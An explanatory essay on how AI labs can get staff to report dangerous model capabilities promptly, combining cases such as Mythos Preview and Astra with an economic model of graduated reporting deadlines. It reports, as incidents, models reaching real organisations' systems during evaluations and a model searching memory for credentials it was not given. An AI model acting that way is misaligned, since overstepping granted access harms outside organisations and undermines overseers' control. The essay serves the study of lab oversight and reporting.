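# Internal reporting channels for staff who discover dangerous AI capabilities

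## What is an internal reporting channel for dangerous capabilities, and why does speed matter?

An internal reporting channel is a route a company sets up for staff to bring findings or concerns to people inside the company who can act on them. The most serious thing staff at an AI company may have to report is a dangerous capability, meaning something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The finder is the staff member who first observes the capability. The lab is the company that develops the model, as represented by the people who decide on training, access and release.

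Labs write down in advance what they count as dangerous. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the company's top threshold for cyber capabilities, called "Critical". A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended real systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them.

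Words like "many" and "significantly" leave room for judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview says it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the weapons threshold. A staff member who has just seen a model do something alarming, and has no team of assessors to help, will probably be even less sure.

### How a dangerous capability comes to light

Labs discover some dangerous capabilities through planned evaluations, when a model's score on a fixed set of tasks jumps. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such jump. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

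Red-teaming is less scripted. Specialists probe a model as an adversary would and follow up on whatever looks promising. A small team at Anthropic spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in widely used software. The results included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

Ordinary use can reveal capabilities and failures that nobody planned to test for. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from explicit training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks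 revealed failures that pre-release evaluations had missed, after which the company paused access.

The last route is a log reviewed afterwards. On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began to review transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, and by the next day it had identified three incidents in which its models had reached real organisations' systems. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 evaluation runs. The earliest incident dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and Anthropic started looking only after it learned of a similar disclosure by OpenAI. For about three months, the company had the evidence in its own records and no one there recognised it. A transcript of a break-in is evidence of what a model can do, even though these were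 incidents rather than capability findings in the strict sense.

### From observation to notice

A finding passes through several people before it leads to any change. OpenAI's discovery that Astra, a model then in development, might be Critical is a recent case with a fairly full public record. The table shows the usual stages alongside this case.

| Stage | What happens | Who has the information | Astra, 2026 |
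|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The finder sees the model do something new | The finder, perhaps with close colleagues | Evaluations in the few days before 7 August |
| Recognition | The finder sees that it could cause severe harm | The same people | OpenAI gives no date |
| Report | The finder tells someone who can act | The finder and the recipient | OpenAI gives no date |
| Checking | Experts try to reproduce and measure the capability | A wider circle of specialists | Expert assessments before 7 August, more evaluations afterwards |
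| Decision | The lab changes training, access or release | Decision-makers and the teams they instruct | On 6 August OpenAI concludes that it "cannot rule out" Critical, and it pauses some internal work |
| Notice to outsiders | The lab tells governments, partners or the public | Everyone the lab chooses to tell | Public statement on 7 August |

The order can vary, and OpenAI acted on the finding well before it had finished checking it. The company paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the pause the same day. OpenAI did not state that the model met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had seen Astra chain previously unknown flaws to fully compromise a hardened browser. If OpenAI had waited for that level of proof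 before acting, nearly four more weeks of work could have gone ahead under the older controls.

Early impressions can also be wrong, which is why the checking stage exists. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. Follow-up showed that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Those claims were good news, but I see no reason to think alarming reports can't be wrong in the same way.

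### Reports that resemble an internal report

One finding can lead to several kinds of report, which differ in who tells whom. An engineer who tells Anthropic's security or safety leads that Mythos Preview can break into operating systems is making an internal report. When Anthropic tells the maintainers of OpenBSD about the flaw in their code, it makes a vulnerability report, in which an outsider tells an organisation about a defect in its product. Carlini and colleagues commit to publishing the details of such flaws no later than 90 plus 45 days after the report. A lab can also receive a vulnerability report, for instance when a user reports a way around a model's safeguards.

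A company files an incident report, usually with a regulator, after something has gone wrong, and some laws require the report within days or hours. In whistleblowing, a staff member discloses information to a regulator or the press, often because the internal channel has failed or seems unsafe.

Labs also owe regulators periodic accounts of risk. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for these, covering both misbehaviour by the models and misuse by insiders. A company can report only what its staff have noticed and passed on, so nearly everything outsiders learn depends on internal reports. It is hard to judge from outside how well internal reporting works. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs disclose information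 including incident reporting and response channels for employees.

### Why delay is costly before release

Labs use their models internally long before releasing them, so a dangerous model can do harm before the public has access to it. Staff who discover a dangerous capability therefore can't assume they have until the launch date to report it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, and some may never be released outside the organisation.

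Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Someone who noticed its abilities on the first day and waited three weeks to report them would have used up half that period. These dates do not show that anyone at Anthropic held a finding back. The period has been longer or shorter for other models. Delaney and colleagues put it at roughly six months for GPT-4, while contractors had three weeks to test GPT-5, though OpenAI's own testing may have run longer.

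During this time a model often has fewer restrictions than it will have after public release. Staff may connect it to training infrastructure, security controls and private code, and some work with "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safety filters. Outsiders see little of this. A malicious insider could misuse the model, someone could steal it, or the model could do damage on its own.

Anthropic had some warning of that last danger. Before opening Mythos Preview to wide internal use, it held the model back for a 24-hour review, which it had not done with earlier models. A team ran about a dozen sets of tests and found no sign of coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic concedes that the review missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only later, in monitored use. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment, nearly all with early versions.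 In several cases the model searched a computer's memory and obtained credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give it. Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response and regards the final version as greatly improved.

That sequence shows why speed matters in practice. Each observation that reached the people in charge of training could change the next version. If it had reached them a month later, people would have already used the model for many more hours. Prompt reporting also gives a lab more options, because restricting access to a model is much easier when fifty people use it than when whole teams depend on it or partners have it.

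### Some vocabulary from economics

Economists have studied a similar problem. *Screening for breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) examines how an organisation can get someone to disclose a discovery promptly when only that person knows it has happened. In one example, a manager notices that a subordinate has acquired a new skill. Headquarters would like to move the worker to a better-suited post, but the manager would rather keep them. The paper is not about AI companies, so applying it to a lab and an employee who discovers a dangerous capability is an inference.

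- The **principal** sets the terms, and the **agent** acts under them. Headquarters is the principal in the example and the manager the agent; here the lab would be the principal and the finder the agent.
- **Private information** is what one side knows and the other does not. In most economic models it concerns *what* is true, such as a worker's ability. Curello and Sinander study private information about *when* something became true.
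- **Verifiable disclosure** means that the agent can prove the discovery once it has happened, and cannot prove it earlier. A finder might do this by running the model in front of a colleague.
- **Commitment** is the principal's ability to fix terms in advance and keep to them later, even when breaking them has become tempting. A promise not to punish late reporters is worth little without it.
- **Discounting** means that people give less weight to what lies further off. In the paper, a benefit or cost *x* that arrives after time *t* has a present weight proportional to *x*·e^(−*rt*), where *r* is the discount rate. At a rate of 10 per cent a week, a cost six weeks away weighs about 55 per cent as much as the same cost today.

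Delay may appeal to someone who expects to lose by reporting because discounting makes a later loss seem smaller.

### The date that only the finder knows

The obvious remedy is a reporting clock, a time limit for reporting such as "within 24 hours of discovery". Its weakness is that the clock starts when the finder observes the capability, and other people may have no way to verify when that was.

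The rule requires staff to report a dangerous capability within 24 hours of discovering it, but the lab observes only when the report arrives. Suppose a researcher sees a model write a working attack on 2 March and reports it on 23 March, claiming it happened the night before. The lab can rerun the test and confirm that the capability is real, but the discovery could have happened on any earlier date when the model was available. The researcher can therefore always claim a discovery time that satisfies the rule. If the researcher never reports at all, the lab has even less to check.

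Tougher penalties do not fix this and may do harm. The lab can penalize only people it can show were late, and in practice those are mainly the people who admit it. Someone who has missed the 24-hour deadline then has a reason to invent a later discovery date or stay silent. The deadline is still of some use because it tells conscientious staff what the lab expects, but they would probably have reported anyway.

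The problem is less serious when a planned evaluation finds the capability, because that usually leaves a dated result that several people can see. A researcher's own session may also leave a log, but the log shows when the model did something, which can be long before anyone understood it. Anthropic could use its transcripts to date one incident to April, although it recognised the incident only in July. In Curello and Sinander's solution, the principal sets a schedule by calendar date, under which the terms for an agent who has not yet disclosed get worse over time, so the principal doesn't need to establish when the agent made the discovery.

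## Why might a researcher wait before reporting?

A researcher might wait to report a dangerous capability because the lab may respond by pausing or restricting work the researcher cares about, as OpenAI did with Astra. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes how both companies answered criticism from their own staff. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, to allow for more security. Such delays probably affect the people building the model most, and those people are also among the most likely to notice what it can do.

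### What the finder, the lab and the public stand to gain or lose

The entries in this table are inferences about a lab that wants to know what its models can do. Some labs may have reasons not to want to know, and the middle column would be different for them.

| | Finder | Lab | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Report now** | Has a clean record and some say in what follows; may lose the project, computing time or a launch, and looks foolish if the result is wrong | Can restrict access while few people use the model; pays for checks and perhaps for a delay | Gets the earliest protection; may wait longer for a useful product |
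| **Report later** | Has time to finish the work and check the result; runs some risk that others discover the delay | Avoids disruption for a while without having chosen to; has fewer options when the report arrives | Bears the risk of theft, misuse or accident in the meantime |
| **Silence** | Escapes the lab's response unless someone else finds the capability | Trains, shares or releases the model under a false belief about its safety | Bears the risk for as long as nobody else notices |

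A prompt report mostly benefits people the researcher will never meet, while much of the burden falls on the researcher's own team. The public's risk during a delay is an externality, the economic term for a harm that someone imposes on others without compensating them.

### What a report can cost the finder

The most immediate risk of reporting is to the researcher's own work. If a report puts a model on hold, the team could lose its computing time to another team, and someone close to finishing an experiment may lose the credit for it. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which an engineer finds a severe safety flaw and the research lead, who wants to release the model, threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The paper also mentions loyalty as a reason for silence. A researcher may like the colleagues whose launch the report would delay.

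Rewards shared with colleagues may also lead a researcher to wait. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research on dishonesty in groups that share a reward, and suggests that a model's deployment or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. This argument is about what staff tell outside reviewers. It probably also applies to internal reports, although a colleague poses less of a legal threat than an outsider.

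Equity is the largest sum at stake for many staff. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them at short notice, and they could then lose lucrative future payouts. The best-known figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, by AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI whistleblowers, puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Kokotajlo's choice was about speaking publicly after he left, so the figure indicates how much a researcher may have at stake, not what staff usually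 lose by reporting internally.

Researchers who own shares in their company may hesitate to report because doing so could lower the share price or lead to dismissal before all their shares vest. Suppose a delayed launch lowers the company's value by 1 per cent. Someone with $2 million in shares loses $20,000, but if they expect to be dismissed for reporting, they may lose all their unvested shares. Fear of dismissal is therefore likely to weigh more than fear for the share price. A bonus tied to a launch date gives a more direct reason to wait, since one person's report can delay the launch. These incentives become more concrete when a company lists on the stock market. The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public within a year, and by late November Anthropic had done so.

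### Doubt, false alarms and other witnesses

An alarming result can turn out to be less significant than it seemed, as happened with the early claims about Mythos Preview's research. The answer may have been in the model's training data, or a faulty test may have passed work that should have failed. A researcher who reports at once may pull specialists away from other work for two days over a false alarm, and may worry that nobody will listen next time.

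There is little direct evidence on how much the fear of seeming alarmist matters inside labs. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told a newspaper that people had long avoided speaking publicly because they feared seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". He campaigns from outside the labs, though, and was describing public statements. An internal report reaches fewer people, but they include the researcher's manager.

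Waiting to check a result is sometimes reasonable, because a report with a reproducible test is more useful than a vague worry. But the person who found the result is rarely the best person to check it, and both doubt and self-interest give them reasons to wait. A researcher with a launch coming up can delay out of self-interest while sincerely believing that they're just being careful.

If several people saw the result, each may hope that another will report it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each witness would lose 1 unit by reporting and 5 units if nobody reported. A lone witness reports, because 1 is less than 5. In the standard solution for *n* witnesses who cannot coordinate, each reports with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between reporting and staying quiet. The chance that nobody reports is then (1/5)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). For two witnesses that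 is 4 per cent. For five it is about 13 per cent, and each of the five reports only a third of the time. Adding witnesses therefore makes silence more likely, at least in this simple model, where they cannot talk to each other. A lab could recreate the lone witness's situation by making one person on each team responsible for reporting.

### A worked example: waiting one week

Suppose, for illustration, that waiting a week is worth 3 units to the finder, who can use the time to finish an experiment before the lab restricts the model. If the lab has a 2 per cent chance of catching the delay and the penalty is 100 units, the expected penalty is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. The finder therefore gains 1 unit on average by waiting.

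More generally, a finder who considers only these factors waits whenever *b* > *p* × *F*, where *b* is the value of waiting, *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty. The next table gives the expected penalty for other values of *p* and *F*, with *b* fixed at 3.

| Chance of detection | Penalty 50 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 200 | Penalty 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5: waits | 1: waits | 2: waits | 4: reports |
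| 2% | 1: waits | 2: waits | 4: reports | 8: reports |
| 5% | 2.5: waits | 5: reports | 10: reports | 20: reports |

The lab needs a detection rate above 3 per cent if the penalty stays at 100, or a penalty above 150 if the detection rate stays at 2 per cent. Either may be hard to achieve. The lab often can't verify the discovery date, and an employer can do little beyond dismissing someone and perhaps cancelling their unvested shares. If 100 units already represents dismissal, the lab can only try to raise the detection rate.

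The calculation is the same the following week, so if nothing else changes, a finder who waits once will keep waiting. After ten weeks, the chance that the lab has caught them is still only about 18 per cent. Reporting may also have become less attractive. If a late report leads to questions that carry a 10 per cent chance of exposing the delay, reporting has an expected loss of 10 units, while another week of silence still brings a net gain of 1.

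The finder's calculation does not include harm to the public. Suppose each week of delay carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone steals or misuses the model, causing 50,000 units of harm. The public's expected loss is then 50 units a week, while the finder gains 3. Waiting is still worthwhile for the finder, but it leaves the finder and the public together 47 units worse off each week, even before any penalty.

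To discourage waiting, the lab only has to raise its expected cost to the finder above 3 units or lower its value below 2, for instance by letting the finder complete the experiment under the new restrictions. The finder doesn't have to bear all 50 units. A flat reward is much less effective. If the lab pays 10 units for a report whenever it arrives, the finder has a reason to report eventually but can collect the same 10 units next week.

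Most researchers presumably care about the public to some degree, and in this example a little concern is enough to make reporting at once the better choice. If the finder counts the public's expected loss of 50 units at 3 per cent of its true size, waiting adds 1.5 units to the finder's own loss, bringing the total to 3.5. But a finder who thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the result is real will put the public's expected loss at 10 units. The same degree of concern then adds only 0.3, which makes waiting the better choice again, so a fairly conscientious person can end up waiting for the same reason as a selfish one.

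### Different reasons for waiting need different remedies

The finder in the worked example has a conflict of interest because the lab's preferred response would leave them worse off. The manager Curello and Sinander describe is in the same position. A simpler reporting form won't help such a person much. The lab has to either make delay worse for the finder or protect the finder from the effects of its response. For example, it could promise that a team whose model is put on hold will keep its computing time for other work, and that the finder will get credit for the discovery.

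Often the researcher and the lab would both want the model restricted if the capability is real, and the researcher delays because of doubt, embarrassment or not knowing whom to tell. In these cases the lab should make reporting easy. It can name a person who accepts half-formed observations, have specialists check them, and make sure that nobody holds a false alarm against the researcher. Penalties for late reporting are a poor fit, because if the deadline runs from when someone recognises a dangerous capability, an unsure researcher has a reason not to look too closely at what they saw.

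A finder may also be more worried than the lab. This person does not want to protect the launch and may well report on the first day. If they wait, they probably expect managers to do nothing or want evidence that nobody can dismiss. A deadline for the lab to reply would therefore help more than a deadline for the finder to report. The lab could also give written reasons for its decision, allow an appeal to someone who is not responsible for the launch, and protect staff who take the matter to a regulator.

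The lab can't tell these people apart, because none of them has reported anything. One person can also have several of these motives at once. For example, a safety researcher with unvested shares might doubt the result, worry about the launch and distrust management.

### What lab staff have said

Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected video interviews with people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Staff in the videos said labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026), a Reuters report. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment research engineer at OpenAI, described the labs as racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that before she left in 2024 the organisation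 was becoming more siloed and its direction harder to influence. Silos could plausibly slow a report, because a researcher who can't see what other teams are doing may not know who needs the information or whether someone has already passed it on.

These interviews are not a fair sample of lab staff. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech account of the project, Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews. Palisade found participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. Safety staff are more likely to worry about the lab's response than to lose a launch because of it. An engineer who kept quiet to protect a release has little reason to discuss it on video, so the public testimony probably understates conflicts of interest.

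There is also evidence that staff speak up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of the technology, and The Irish Times quotes a colleague's reaction in a staff group chat: "It's what we've all been saying." Workers at several labs then urged top executives to pause development, according to six anonymous people. Two safety researchers, Evan Hubinger at Anthropic and Julie Steele at OpenAI, published their own concerns. AIWI documents six named whistleblowing cases from AI labs and other technology companies, and in all six the person tried internal channels before going outside. But such a collection can't include people who never raised a concern. A general worry about the pace of AI is also easier to share in a group chat than a specific finding that would delay a colleague's model.

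Anonymous accounts of the pressure to ship are harsher. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. AIWI's collection includes anonymous reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. The insiders said that when testing lasted six months, evaluators had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. If those accounts are accurate, a test lasting only days would have missed such capabilities, and finding them later would depend more on individual staff noticing and reporting them. AIWI took these accounts from public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them.

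Some researchers also wait because they fear punishment. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that three safety researchers fired by OpenAI said their dismissals could discourage others from raising concerns.

### Do staff know and trust their channels?

Interviews with current and former insiders in *Call on AI companies*, an appeal to labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, suggest that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One insider was poorly informed about the procedures and added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". If asking about the channel looks suspicious, a lab needs to explain how it works without waiting for staff to ask. Another insider expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A promise not to fire anyone would do little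 to reassure that person, who might worry about duller assignments or a place on a weaker team. These two anonymous remarks don't show how common either view is.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of the "AI workers" surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

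The survey offers only weak evidence about frontier labs. "AI workers" could include people at companies that build products on someone else's model. The question also covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so a person who once kept quiet about an inflated marketing claim would count towards the 82 per cent. Someone who says nothing in a meeting may also still write to the safety team later. The figures for blacklisting and equity are more useful for identifying what people fear than for estimating how often dangerous findings go unreported.

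AIWI developed a better-targeted survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how they evaluate a concern and which channels they would use. Respondents remain anonymous, and questions about industry details help to filter out people who don't work at a lab. AIWI plans to publish a report. Staff with strong views may be the most likely to respond. AIWI also says it does not compare or rank companies, so the results are unlikely to show which lab's staff most trust their reporting channel.

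## How can graduated deadlines make prompt reporting worthwhile?

Curello and Sinander propose a calendar schedule in which the principal announces at the start how well it will treat the agent on each future date if no report has arrived, and how much a report will be worth to the agent on each date. Both decline over time. An agent who waits keeps the pre-report terms for longer but gets less for the report, and the principal can set the schedule so that the gain from waiting equals the loss.

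Everything below about labs and dangerous capabilities is an inference from Curello and Sinander's theory. Theorem numbers follow the version published in *Theoretical Economics* in November 2025. Earlier drafts number the results differently.

### The set-up

Suppose a lab gives a research team open access to a new model. Let *u* be the team's level of access, from 0 (no access) to 1 (fully open access). A value of 0.25 could mean access for a quarter of the time. The lab's weekly benefit depends on *u* and on whether the lab knows about a dangerous capability.

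In the paper's Example 1, the agent is a manager who wants to keep a newly skilled worker. Here the agent is a team that would lose open access to its model. The lab gets *v*0 = 1 a week from the team's open work. Once the lab knows that the model is dangerous, it can get *v*1 = 4 a week by restricting the model instead. The team example and all the numbers are illustrations that do not come from the paper.

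| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *F*0(*u*) | The most the lab can get before a report while giving the team terms *u* | *u*·*v*0 = *u* |
| *F*1(*u*) | The most the lab can get after a report while giving the team terms *u* | (1 − *u*)·*v*1 + *u*·*v*0 = 4 − 3*u* |
| *u*0 | The terms at which *F*0 peaks, so the lab's favourite terms before a report | 1 |
| *u*1 | The terms at which *F*1 peaks, so the lab's favourite terms after a report | 0 |
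| *u*\* | The highest terms, up to *u*0, at which *F*0 and *F*1 have the same slope, or 0 if there are none | 0 |
| *G*(*t*) | The probability that the team has made the discovery by week *t* | 1 − e^(−0.1*t*) |
| *r* | The discount rate | 0.1 a week |

Economists call *F*0 and *F*1 utility possibility frontiers. Each must be a straight line or bend downwards, so that each further gain for the team takes at least as much from the lab as the last equal gain did. The conflict of interest is the condition *u*1 < *u*0. If the lab did what it liked best at each moment, the team would have full access before a report and none afterwards, so the team would keep quiet.

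A team that stays silent ends up with terms at the level *u*\*. When *F*0 is a straight line, the gap between *F*1 and *F*0 is widest at *u*\*, so a report is worth most to the lab there.

The lab fixes two things in advance. One is *x*(*t*), the terms at date *t* for a team that has not reported. The other is *X*(*t*), the value to the team of everything it will receive from date *t* onwards if it reports then. To compare a stream of future terms with a single number, Curello and Sinander take a weighted average in which later dates count for less. The value of staying silent for ever from date *t* is

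*S*(*t*) = *r* ∫ e^(−*r*(*s*−*t*)) *x*(*s*) d*s*, with *s* running from *t* to infinity.

A value of 0.25 is therefore as good as having a quarter of full access for ever. The schedule is incentive-compatible if a team that has made the discovery can't do better by delaying or by never reporting. For every date *t* and every delay *d*, this requires:

- *X*(*t*) ≥ *r* ∫ e^(−*r*(*s*−*t*)) *x*(*s*) d*s* + e^(−*rd*) *X*(*t*+*d*), with *s* running from *t* to *t*+*d*. Reporting now must be at least as good as enjoying the silent terms for a while and then reporting.
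- *X*(*t*) ≥ *S*(*t*). Reporting now must be at least as good as silence.

Neither condition depends on the discovery date. A team that made its discovery yesterday and a team that made it three weeks ago face the same choice today and earn the same amount by reporting now, so the lab only needs to know today's date. A late reporter also has no reason to claim a later discovery date, because an earlier one carries no extra penalty.

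### Why the finder ends up indifferent

Many schedules satisfy these conditions, including extremely generous ones, so Curello and Sinander discard every schedule that another one dominates. One schedule dominates another if it is at least as good for the principal however early or late the discovery is likely to come, and strictly better in some cases. By their Proposition 0, any schedule that survives has *X*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) at every date, so the finder is indifferent between reporting now, reporting later and never reporting.

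If the finder strictly prefers to report, the lab doesn't always benefit from cutting the reward. When the reward is already below *u*1, cutting it hurts the lab as well, because *F*1 slopes upwards there. In its simplest form, the full argument uses weekly periods. Suppose the finder strictly prefers reporting this week to waiting a week. Then at least one of three things must be true: this week's reward is above *u*1, this week's silent terms are below *u*1, or next week's reward is below *u*1. If none of them held, waiting would be worth at least *u*1 and reporting at most *u*1, which contradicts the strict preference.

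Whenever the finder strictly prefers to report, the lab can improve its own position with a small change that leaves the finder willing to report. It can lower this week's reward, raise this week's silent terms or raise next week's reward, moving the number towards *u*1.

In practice, I would not rely on exact indifference to get people to report. A finder who cares even slightly about the public would report, but one who slightly dreads the embarrassment of a false alarm would not. A lab could therefore add a small premium to every reward. In the example, a constant premium of 0.05 would leave the team about 0.005 worse off for a week's delay, which is 5 per cent of the value of a week's full access.

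### Why the good terms should come first

When *F*0 is a straight line up to *u*0, as in the research team example, Theorem 1 rules out every schedule except those with a single deadline. A silent team gets the full terms *u*0 until a fixed date *T*, and *u*\* from then on.

The reason is what Curello and Sinander call front-loading. Suppose a silent research team gets either a quarter of full access for ever, or full access for about 2.9 weeks and then nothing. Both schedules are worth 0.25 to the team at the start. After two weeks, the constant schedule is still worth 0.25, but the deadline schedule is worth only 0.08 because the team has already enjoyed most of the benefit. Since a report must be worth as much as silence, the lab now has to offer a reporting team 0.25 under the constant schedule but only 0.08 under the deadline.

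Front-loading costs the lab nothing before the report if *F*0 is straight. Half of full access for two weeks is then as good for the lab as full access for one week and none the next, apart from discounting. Formally, the lab's expected value is

*F*0(*X*(0)) + **E**[e^(−*rτ*) (*F*1 − *F*0)(*X*(*τ*))],

where *τ* is the unknown discovery date and **E** is the average over its possible values. Front-loading leaves *F*0(*X*(0)) unchanged. It lowers *X*(*τ*) towards *u*\*, where the gap between *F*1 and *F*0 is widest, so the other term rises. In the example, the lab gets 1.75 from the constant schedule and 2.125 from the deadline.

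### A worked deadline for a research team

To find the best date, consider what happens if the lab moves the deadline *T* slightly later. If the team has found nothing by then, the lab gains a little more open work, worth *v*0 per unit of time. The probability of this is 1 − *G*(*T*). If the team has already reported, its reward has to be slightly larger, because silence would have been worth slightly more. Each extra unit of access then costs the lab *v*1 − *v*0, since the model stays open when it would be better restricted. The probability of this is *G*(*T*). The two effects carry the same discount, so at the best deadline

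(1 − *G*(*T*))·*v*0 = *G*(*T*)·(*v*1 − *v*0), which simplifies to *G*(*T*) = *v*0/*v*1.

The same answer comes from writing out the lab's total value as a function of *T*:

*v*0(1 − e^(−*rT*)) + *v*1[*G*(*T*)e^(−*rT*) + ∫ e^(−*rt*) d*G*(*t*)], with *t* running from *T* to infinity.

Its derivative is *r*e^(−*rT*)(*v*0 − *v*1·*G*(*T*)), which is positive until *G*(*T*) reaches *v*0/*v*1 and negative afterwards.

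With *v*0 = 1 and *v*1 = 4, the deadline should fall when there is a 25 per cent chance that the team has already made the discovery. Solving 1 − e^(−0.1*T*) = 0.25 gives *T* = −10 × ln(0.75), or about 2.9 weeks. The discount rate affects the value of a report but not the deadline. That value is 1 − e^(−0.1(*T*−*t*)) until the deadline and 0 afterwards.

| Week | Report now | Wait a week, then report | Never report |
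|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.095 + 0.905 × 0.171 = 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.171 | 0.095 + 0.905 × 0.084 = 0.171 | 0.171 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.084 + 0 = 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows of the waiting column, 0.095 is the value of one more week of full access, and 0.905 is the discount on a reward that arrives a week later. The team gains nothing by delaying in any row. After the deadline, it has nothing left to protect, so it loses nothing by reporting.

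Suppose the lab opens the model to the team on 24 February, which makes the deadline 16 March. The researcher in the earlier example sees the model write a working attack on 2 March, but reports it on 23 March and claims it happened the night before. Under a 24-hour rule, that lie benefits the researcher. Under this schedule, the lab doesn't need to find out which day the attack happened, because a report on 2 March is worth about 0.18 to the researcher and a report after three weeks of silence is also worth 0.18, all of it from access before 16 March.

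### How much the date matters

The next table gives the lab's expected value for several deadlines in the same example.

| Deadline | Lab's value | Chance that a team reaches the deadline having found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1 week | 2.08 | 90% |
| 2.9 weeks | 2.13 | 75% |
| 6.9 weeks | 2.00 | 50% |
| 10 weeks | 1.83 | 37% |
| Never | 1.00 | none reach it |

A lab that could observe the discovery directly would leave access open until then and restrict the model afterwards, which would be worth 2.50. The best deadline is only slightly better than shutting the team out from the first day, and most of the loss caused by the finder's private information remains. Other numbers would give different results, but the theory only identifies the best schedule available, which may still not be a good one.

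The best deadline depends on how soon discoveries tend to come. Halving the discovery rate from 0.1 a week to 0.05 would move the deadline from 2.9 weeks to 5.8. Curello and Sinander prove more generally that when *F*0 is straight, the later the discovery is likely to be, the later the best deadline. They also show, in Proposition 1, that a deadline can be too early to make sense under any beliefs about timing. A deadline is too early if even a report on the first day would earn the finder less than *u*1, because the lab would then prefer to be more generous.

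When *u*\* is above 0, Proposition 2 says the deadline must make the average of *F*1′(*X*(*τ*)) over the possible discovery dates zero, where *F*1′ is the slope of *F*1. Early finders receive better terms than the lab would like and late finders may receive worse ones, and the right deadline balances these two errors. The condition can't apply to the research team, because *u*\* is 0 there and the slope of *F*1 is −3 everywhere. In their 2021 working paper, Curello and Sinander prove a broader condition that covers this case and gives the same answer, *G*(*T*) = *v*0/*v*1.

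### When the terms should decline gradually

If *F*0 is straight, half of full access gives the lab half the benefit. Perhaps more often, the first cuts in access do little harm. A team might lose its overnight runs with little effect on its work, while losing its last few hours of access would stop the project. *F*0 is then curved, and intermediate terms are better for the lab than switching between full access and none.

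By Theorem 2, the best terms for a silent agent in this case start at *u*0 and decline towards *u*\*, but the decline may be gradual, which is what makes the deadline graduated. The theorem holds under mild conditions: the discovery hasn't already happened at the start, it could still come arbitrarily late, and the frontiers are reasonably smooth.

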